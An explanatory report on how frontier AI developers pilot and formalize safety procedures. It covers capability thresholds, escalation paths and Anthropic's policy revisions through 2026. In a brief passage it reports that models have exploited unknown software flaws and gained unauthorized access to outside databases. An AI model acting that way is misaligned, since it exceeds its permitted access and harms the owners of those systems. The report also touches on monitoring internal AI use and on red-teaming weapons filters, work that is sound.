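# Piloting frontier AI safety procedures before formalizing them

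## What safety procedures are and what it means to pilot them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since 2023, the companies that build them have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

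METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards, meaning measures that lower risk, such as a misuse filter or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

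Governments have started to write similar procedures into law, but much in these procedures is still guesswork. Nobody has established how high a test score should be before a company treats it as a concern, or how many days the company should have to report it to someone outside. One way to find out is to pilot a procedure, which means using it for a limited time, or with a limited number of participants, to learn whether to adopt, change or drop it. The alternative is to formalize the procedure immediately, which means making it binding or hard to change through company policy, a standard, a contract or law.

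### One model, step by step

The example here is Heron, an invented model at an invented company. The company's framework follows the general plan of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but its numbers are made up.

Long before Heron exists, the company has chosen a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a decision once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the level at which a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

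*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares capability thresholds with the alternatives. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A threshold based on risk, like the permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation, ties the rule directly to harm, but AI has no comparable accident record for estimating that risk. Meta starts from outcomes. It describes a catastrophe and asks whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause it. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise. The Forum says it is still an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

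When training ends, the company runs a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do to judge whether it has reached a threshold. No one can test directly for harm on a severe scale, so as a stand-in the testers give Heron 200 descriptions of laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and ask it to find the fault. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less able than it is, so careful testers use a version that does not refuse and give it tools. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Companies also test at different intervals. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold, while Microsoft tests its models at least every six months.

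The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), written for the first AI Safety Summit, offers a demanding standard for such tests, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. In it, the government conceded that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect all the risks reliably enough.

Heron finds the fault in 64 percent of the cases. This sets off an alarm, because the company has set an early-warning threshold at 60 percent, which a model should cross before it reaches the capability threshold itself. The figure of 60 is a guess. If Heron is harmless, the company has a false alarm, meaning that it has judged a safe model dangerous. If the threshold had been 70 percent and Heron were dangerous, the company would have judged it safe, an error called a miss. Real companies can also choose round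 numbers. Magic, a developer of coding models, chose 50 percent on a programming benchmark as the point at which it would have to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests, and reserved the right to raise the figure.

The right distance between the early-warning mark and the capability threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how much better the next model will be by the time it is tested. Google DeepMind may move its "alert thresholds" if fast progress has used up the safety buffer, or if a model that triggered an alert turns out to be far from the critical level. This flexibility is sensible while the numbers are uncertain, but it also lets the company clear an alert by raising the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was justified.

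Heron's result now enters the escalation path, a fixed route with set deadlines and powers that takes a warning sign to the people who can decide what to do. The testers have five working days to inform a safety committee, and the committee has ten to make a recommendation. At Amazon, such a report goes to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Magic's engineers must tell the leadership and the board immediately. Legislators have also had to set deadlines for reporting safety incidents to the state. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California and the European Union's code of practice use tiered deadlines. The drafters reached different answers to much the same problem, which suggests that none of them had evidence to settle it.

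Someone then makes the final decision. At Heron's company, that is the chief executive, who is responsible for the launch date as well as for safety. Naver leaves this decision to its board, Cohere to its chief scientist, and Microsoft to executive officers or their delegates. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without saying what that is.

The chief executive delays Heron's release until engineers have added a misuse filter and tightened protection of the weights. The company then assesses the remaining risk. Companies differ in how they decide whether protection is sufficient. xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before release. Google DeepMind weighs several considerations, including whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker protection,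 which would lower the standard for release. If Heron passes, it goes on sale, and the company includes the remaining risk in its next risk report, a periodic public assessment of the overall risk from its models.

Real frameworks are rarely as specific as Heron's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. This vagueness matters for piloting because a trial can only test a rule if the rule is specific enough for people to tell whether it has failed.

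### Forms a trial can take

The loosest form of pilot is a policy that its owner says it may revise. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey contain a clause on updating. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and labels its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory". Its *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, issued in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk). When OpenAI issued the guidelines, it said it expected them to change and was working on a framework to codify them.

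A company that acts on such a policy learns where the wording is unclear and how much work the tests take, but not whether a different rule would have worked better, because it did not test one at the same time. Revisions are also hard to interpret, since a new version number does not show whether the company dropped a requirement because experience showed it was useless or because a launch was due.

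In a shadow run, people apply a draft rule to real cases and record the results without acting on them. Heron's company could keep the 60 percent mark in force and note, for each new model, what a 50 percent mark would have triggered. After six models, it would know how many more alarms the stricter mark triggers and how much expert time each one takes. It would learn little about how staff behave when a result can stop a launch, since nobody has much reason to fight or game a result that has no consequences. If only the draft rule flags a dangerous model, someone needs the authority to end the exercise and act.

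A drill rehearses an escalation path using an invented event. In its 2025 policy, for instance, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents such as the need to pause training. Drills are cheap and quickly expose practical faults, such as a committee that has no quorum in August or two executives who each believe the other has the power to withdraw a model. But a drill supplies the warning sign at the start, so it doesn't test whether the company's evaluations would have produced it. The participants also know that no revenue is at stake.

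In a trial with few participants, some companies or sites put a procedure into real use, with real consequences, while the rest carry on as before. The organisers can then compare the two groups. The weakness is that volunteers tend to be willing and well staffed, so a procedure that works for them may fail at a company that resents it.

A phase-in applies a rule in stages, perhaps starting with the largest developers, or with reporting duties before penalties. Early stages reveal practical problems while only some developers are subject to the rule. A phase-in counts as a pilot only if the results of early stages can still change later ones. If the legislature has already fixed the whole schedule, officials can learn how to carry out the rule, but they are no longer considering whether to have it.

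Finally, a government can impose a rule on everyone for a limited time, with a forced review, a date or event at which the rule lapses or must be decided on again. This is the only form of pilot that shows how unwilling participants respond, including how they evade the rule. Because the rule covers everyone, though, there is no comparison group. The forced review guarantees a decision, but that decision may be to renew the rule without much thought.

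Pilots that use real models will tend to gather more evidence that a rule is too strict than that it is too lax. False alarms are visible at once, because a delayed launch costs money and the people who bear the cost complain. A miss, in which an unsafe model passes, looks just like a correct verdict of "safe" until something goes wrong, which may happen after the trial or never. Organisers can counter this bias by looking for misses, for example by having a second team retest models that passed.

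### From internal policy to statute

Degrees of formalization can be ordered by who has to agree before a rule can change. A team can rewrite an internal guideline in an afternoon. Changing a published company policy usually requires senior approval and attracts notice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* advises firms to specify in advance how they will update their frameworks and any events that should trigger an update. Changing a joint commitment also requires the agreement of the other signatories. One example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several leading companies released in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path toward a self-regulation standard. Changes to a standard or code of practice need the consent of the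 body that issues it, changes to a contract need the consent of the other party, and changes to a statute need a legislature.

Over three years the procedures have moved a long way up this scale. In October 2023 the UK government described thresholds, lower buffer thresholds and named decision-makers, but warned that the list was not mandatory policy. It expected progress toward a robust framework to be "iterative". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

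The degrees can also mix. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. Developers still draft the text, but anything they first wrote as a provisional guess now has legal force.

A guess in that position may become a default, the provisional choice that stays in force when nobody acts to change it. The default may also become entrenched, surviving because it has become hard to change, whatever the evidence. Suppose a statute adopted Heron's 60 percent mark. Auditors would train on it, companies would plan launches around it, and a regulator who later learned that 45 was the better figure would have to persuade all of them to switch. Even without a statute, a company can find its published policy nearly as hard to change once customers and staff have organised themselves around it.

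### The dilemma of timing

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described the underlying problem in 1980. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet understand what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

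Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI moves so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay could expose society to serious harm. Models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so the harm is no longer speculative. The Carnegie group sees SB 53 as a partial way out because the law generates evidence for later policy. They also expect California's first choices in applying it, such as which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, to shape the state's handling of AI risk for years.

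Collingridge was concerned that technologies become hard to change, and the Carnegie group had the same concern about rules. A pilot keeps a rule easy to change while people learn from it. Meanwhile, the technology becomes harder to change as customers build on the models and competitors match them, and if the pilot rule is too weak, people remain exposed to harm until the pilot ends. How long a pilot can justify delaying a formal rule depends on how quickly it produces evidence and how bad the harm could be while it runs.

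### Five questions to ask of a pilot

Organisers often call a whole procedure "piloted" when they have tested only part of it. Five questions help separate the parts, and they apply to trials in slaughterhouses and nuclear plants as well as at AI companies.

1. What was provisional? A company may put its cut-off on trial and treat the choice of decider as settled.
2. Who took part? The answer limits how far the results carry over to companies that stayed out.
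3. What did the organisers measure? Hours of work and numbers of alarms are easy to count. Misses are not.
4. What changed as a result? If no outcome could have altered the rule, the exercise was a rollout.
5. What stayed in place without anyone having tested it? After a year's trial Heron's company might replace 60 percent with 55 and keep the same laboratory questions, the same five-day deadline and the same chief executive with the final word.

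## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The revisions are the longest public record of a developer trying out capability thresholds on its own products.

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3 was the next, stricter set. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it better understood what models at those levels could do.

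Anthropic was the only company in this trial, and it wrote the rules, ran the tests and mostly graded its own results. It was also unclear how much of the policy was provisional. Anthropic described it as a living document and reserved the right to revise even its main commitments, but many readers took it as a promise to stop development if the safeguards were not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, has accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

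The log of changes that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website explains most of the revisions.

| Version | In force from | Notable content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; two levels of automated research instead of one |
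| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite: risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, no implied commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of automated research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
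| 3.4 | July 2026 | Current definition of automated research, with two ways to meet it |

### The first year's review

When version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept to version 1.0. It found four shortcomings and judged that all had posed minimal risk.

In one case, Anthropic missed a testing deadline. The policy called for tests every three months, and the latest round finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days let its testers draw out the model's abilities more fully. Version 2.0 of the policy defined the interval more clearly and lengthened it to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

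Another issue concerned the tests of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own. Version 1.0 of the policy listed placeholder tasks representing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The testers replaced them with tasks they considered better, but on one reading of the policy, they should have amended the text first. Version 2.0 removed this ambiguity.

Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It responded by keeping a systematic record of such gaps.

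The remaining shortcoming was harder to fix. Version 1.0 called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model could not become dangerous before the next test. In one domain, the testers had not designed their tests to establish this margin. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not predict the margin with any confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It changed the policy to note the problem.

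The late tests and missing amendment were failures to follow a rule, but the weak testing and unproven buffer were more serious because they give reason to doubt a verdict of "safe". The remedies did not reflect this difference. Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by doubling the interval between tests, but left the buffer, which was meant to prevent misses, as an acknowledged gap. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. Both conclusions were reasonable after a year in which it could mainly observe how awkward the policy was to follow. It could not yet learn whether the thresholds were in the right place, because it had not judged any model to have reached ASL-3.

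### ASL-3 and the zone of ambiguity

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to reconsider the capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It met that condition two months later, in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards, starting with its model Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic did so without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold. It had tests of biological knowledge that were quick and easy to run, and a model that failed them was almost certainly too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Once models began to pass most of these tests, Anthropic could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about biology without being much use to a novice trying to make something in a laboratory. Anthropic called this middle ground a "zone of ambiguity".

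Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people attempt real laboratory work with or without a model's help and researchers compare how far each group gets. The results remained ambiguous, and by the time the trial ended, Anthropic had stronger models than the one tested.

The delay undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds that a model gives novices real help, its more capable successors probably give at least as much, but a finding of little help applies only to the model tested, which the company may already have replaced. A developer that waits for laboratory evidence before acting will therefore tend to rely on outdated reassurances.

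Anthropic treated the uncertainty as enough reason to act. It built classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and it reported that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. If the model was in fact harmless, the downsides of the false alarm were the cost of the filters and the inconvenience to people whose legitimate questions they blocked.

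The precaution did less to help Anthropic persuade governments and competitors to act too, which was the policy's other aim. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide the evidence, but it acknowledged in 2026 that a company makes a weak case to legislators when it can only say it is unable to rule out a danger.

The security half of ASL-3 was less clear. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the activation, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision because the earlier text had already excluded the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the model's weights, which he considered unrealistic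 in the time available. He may well be right. But the company chose the easier reading just as it had to meet the standard, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening the requirement.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, during which its own record would have counted the safeguard as working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is about the report, describes how the company then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

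OpenAI made a similar precautionary choice in July 2025. It released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and act for its user, under the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds let it instead record a warning and still hold that a model is below the critical level. For automated research, the model card for its Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as "not reached", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Outsiders cannot tell from that label whether the model was close to either level or well below it.

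### Defining automated research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. If models speed up the development of their own successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards for them, and people at the company could lose track of how the work is done. It has been difficult to specify what a tester should look for.

In 2023 the policy's thresholds were based on single tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By 2025 they were based on jobs and the pace of progress. Version 2.1 set a lower threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one at which it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

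The lower level became difficult to apply within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached the level, the policy would have required a written case identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic published a report of that kind anyway. As with ASL-3, it acted as if the model might have reached the level, in a case where doing so required little extra effort.

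Two weeks later, version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that the overall abilities of AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to show that the two are far apart. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Capabilities grow through bigger training runs and better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra puts the required speedup at two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power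 for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra roughly estimates that labour must now be about ten times as productive.

Under the same assumptions, if researchers became only twice as productive, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by perhaps 20 to 30 percent. Version 3.0 could therefore be read in a way that would have put Anthropic past the threshold much earlier. A single round of public comment revealed this ambiguity, which is a good argument for publishing a draft threshold before anything depends on it.

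The version in force since July 2026 has two routes to the threshold, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic must "observe or expect". To judge this, the company compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

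These definitions are better than the one from February, but they also changed the threshold. A company's fastest sustained period is at least as fast as its average, so doubling the fastest pace is harder than doubling the average for 2018 to 2024. The word "expect" also lets Anthropic declare a crossing before it appears in the data. Benchmarks measure existing models, so a company that waited for them would act too late.

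### The factor of two

Anthropic applied its new definition in its August 2026 risk report. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The unpublished version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the episode, quotes from it. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read that version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly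 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be below the level of real danger. METR did not claim that the models had likely crossed the threshold, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not yet done so in July.

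On the same day, METR released a broader study of Anthropic's pace of research. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models, on tasks with clear specifications, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. AP (2026) reported the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

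These ranges are much too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.00, so they can't establish which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. There was a similar zone of ambiguity in biology. Giving the threshold a number did make it easier to discuss, and it exposed the gap between Anthropic's public and private wording.

The two comparisons also use different baselines. METR measured the new pace against the company's previous year and a half, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. According to Brinsa, METR cautioned that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look bigger than it was. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup in October 2026 to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls, staff said the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster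 at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though the twelvefold figure is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would take.

Judgments also depended on which models people could see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The recent unreleased models made that reading hard to defend and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Cotra compared METR's public report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check these claims.

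Anthropic's own position changed between October 26 and November 10. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires a company doing so to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of progress rather than on what its current models had shown. The day before, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the documentation was about a single model and the prospectus was about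 the company's direction.

### Whether the penalty bent the verdict

Nine months before Anthropic declared the threshold met, version 3.0 had removed the implied commitment to pause development when safeguards were not ready. Crossing the threshold therefore no longer had the consequence that many people had associated with it. Karnofsky had been pushing to remove the commitment since February 2025.

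Karnofsky's argument starts from what the old policy did well. He sees a public goal as a forcing function, which gets a large organisation to do something it would otherwise put off. ASL-3 worked this way, as a goal that was ambitious but achievable. To stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons, engineers had to build classifiers into products that other teams ran, staff had to deal with customers whom the filters wrongly blocked, and partner companies had to use the same filters on their own platforms. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something very like the policy.

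The text on ASL-4 was vague, but people inside Anthropic generally took it to mean protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it almost as much. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable state operations "currently not possible".

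A tester who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore, in effect, have been telling the company to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky says he felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he concluded that people find it hard to give an answer when a policy attaches an unbearable penalty to it. He also thought a pause by one company would do little good, since at least some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

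Karnofsky is defending a change that he led, so his account should be discounted somewhat. But revealing that his employer's safety verdicts were under pressure did not help the company, and the mechanism is plausible. A shadow run has the opposite weakness, because nothing depends on its result.

Version 3.0 separated the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It can change these goals but has promised to grade itself on them publicly.

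Critics saw this as a retreat. If a company can remove a commitment shortly before it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have little reason to rely on the commitments that remain. Some had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises and were more troubled that its leaders seemed to take no responsibility for the lack of regulation. The timing supports the critics. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold much like the "dramatic acceleration" of version 2.1. By Karnofsky's own account, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at that level.

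Anthropic could also have kept its commitment and later used an exception like the one METR suggested in 2023, when it first proposed such policies. METR's clause would let a company continue if its competitors were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky rejected this option because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from in the meantime, and because he expected the announcement to cause no alarm. The second reason is a guess about how the public and governments would have reacted, and Anthropic's decision means it will not be tested.

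If Karnofsky was right about the pressure, Anthropic's assessments should have become franker once the penalty was gone. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other, later evidence. The miscounted answer may have been a mistake, though it favored Anthropic's conclusion. In August the company chose "not yet" for the public version and "plausible" for the private one. A company evidently has reasons to play down crossing a threshold even when its policy no longer obliges it to stop.

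The November declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction better, and Anthropic probably would not have made it so readily if it had then had to stop work. But other things had changed besides the lighter penalty. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, and METR had published its finding five days earlier. Either the legal risk or the finding might have led Anthropic to make the same declaration under the old policy.

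Some evidence supports his view that achievable goals get more done. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September, and judged in October that it had met the goal. This was a real research problem, and Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of solving it. Other goals were easier, and it had met one by April simply by launching some research projects. When a company sets and grades its own goals, meeting them early may also mean that it aimed low.

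### A pause without a rule

Under version 3.1, Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It used some of that freedom in November 2026, when it held back its newest model to give researchers time to develop new protections (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

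Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic could still pause after dropping its commitment to do so, and the delay supports him on that point. But the delay also shows that the company gave up a condition outsiders could ask about. They could have asked whether the condition for a pause in an if-then commitment had been met, whereas the condition now is that Anthropic's leaders are satisfied, which only those leaders know.

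The delay also seems to fall short of what crossing the automated-research threshold calls for. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release. The danger behind this threshold comes from models used inside the company, and delaying a product does not by itself limit that use. Under the current policy, as Zinner describes it, Anthropic plans to address this danger with an "eyes on everything" system that would record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats from people or AI systems. After declaring the threshold met, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

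Over nine versions of its policy, Anthropic has tested its evaluations, its wording and one set of safeguards under real conditions. It has never had to halt its research because a model crossed a threshold, so nobody knows who would carry out such an order or how long the halt would last under commercial pressure. The factor of two is also untested. It is a round number, like the 60 percent mark at Heron's company. METR judged the risk in July to be low, which suggests only that the danger lies somewhere above that level.

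## Escalation paths at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on who reports warnings that could lead to an order to halt research, and to whom. The rules are fairly precise about who makes the final decision but much vaguer about how quickly warnings must be passed on.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test each covered model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing, such as a laboratory study. It later judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group's chair decides its position if necessary.

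The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. They can do so without consulting the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board can demand reports and reverse decisions.

The board had a stronger position under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The team that ran the evaluations was to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The board was to receive documents without having to ask, and the leadership was to consult it on appointments to the advisory group. The 2025 decision-making rules contain none of these provisions. The board can still reverse a decision, but it is less assured of hearing about one in time.

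Both versions have a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly. Staff can ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. Neither version sets a deadline. The beta illustrated the fast track with an invented case in which testers forecast that a model will reach the critical level of cyber risk within six months. The advisory group agrees with the testers, the chief executive agrees with the group, and the board does not overrule them. The example therefore doesn't show what happens when people disagree, which is when a real escalation path is most likely to fail.

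Incidents have a separate escalation path. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, summarises an internal incident response plan. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity and notify the relevant teams. The summary gives no time limits for these steps and mentions only the external deadlines for reporting to the authorities.

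### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives more power to one official. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. Company experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

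The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer's approval is a real requirement, the officer has a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the officer also works at a company the chief executive runs, and outsiders can't tell whether the veto or the chief executive's authority would matter more in a dispute.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board, normally receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also give their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument tempting. The trust can also demand an outside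 review of a report.

Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously or by name. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company must investigate "promptly", protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. In February 2026 Anthropic added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, and it published the change a month later. The informal route may be useful because people who notice something odd often do not know yet whether it breaks a rule.

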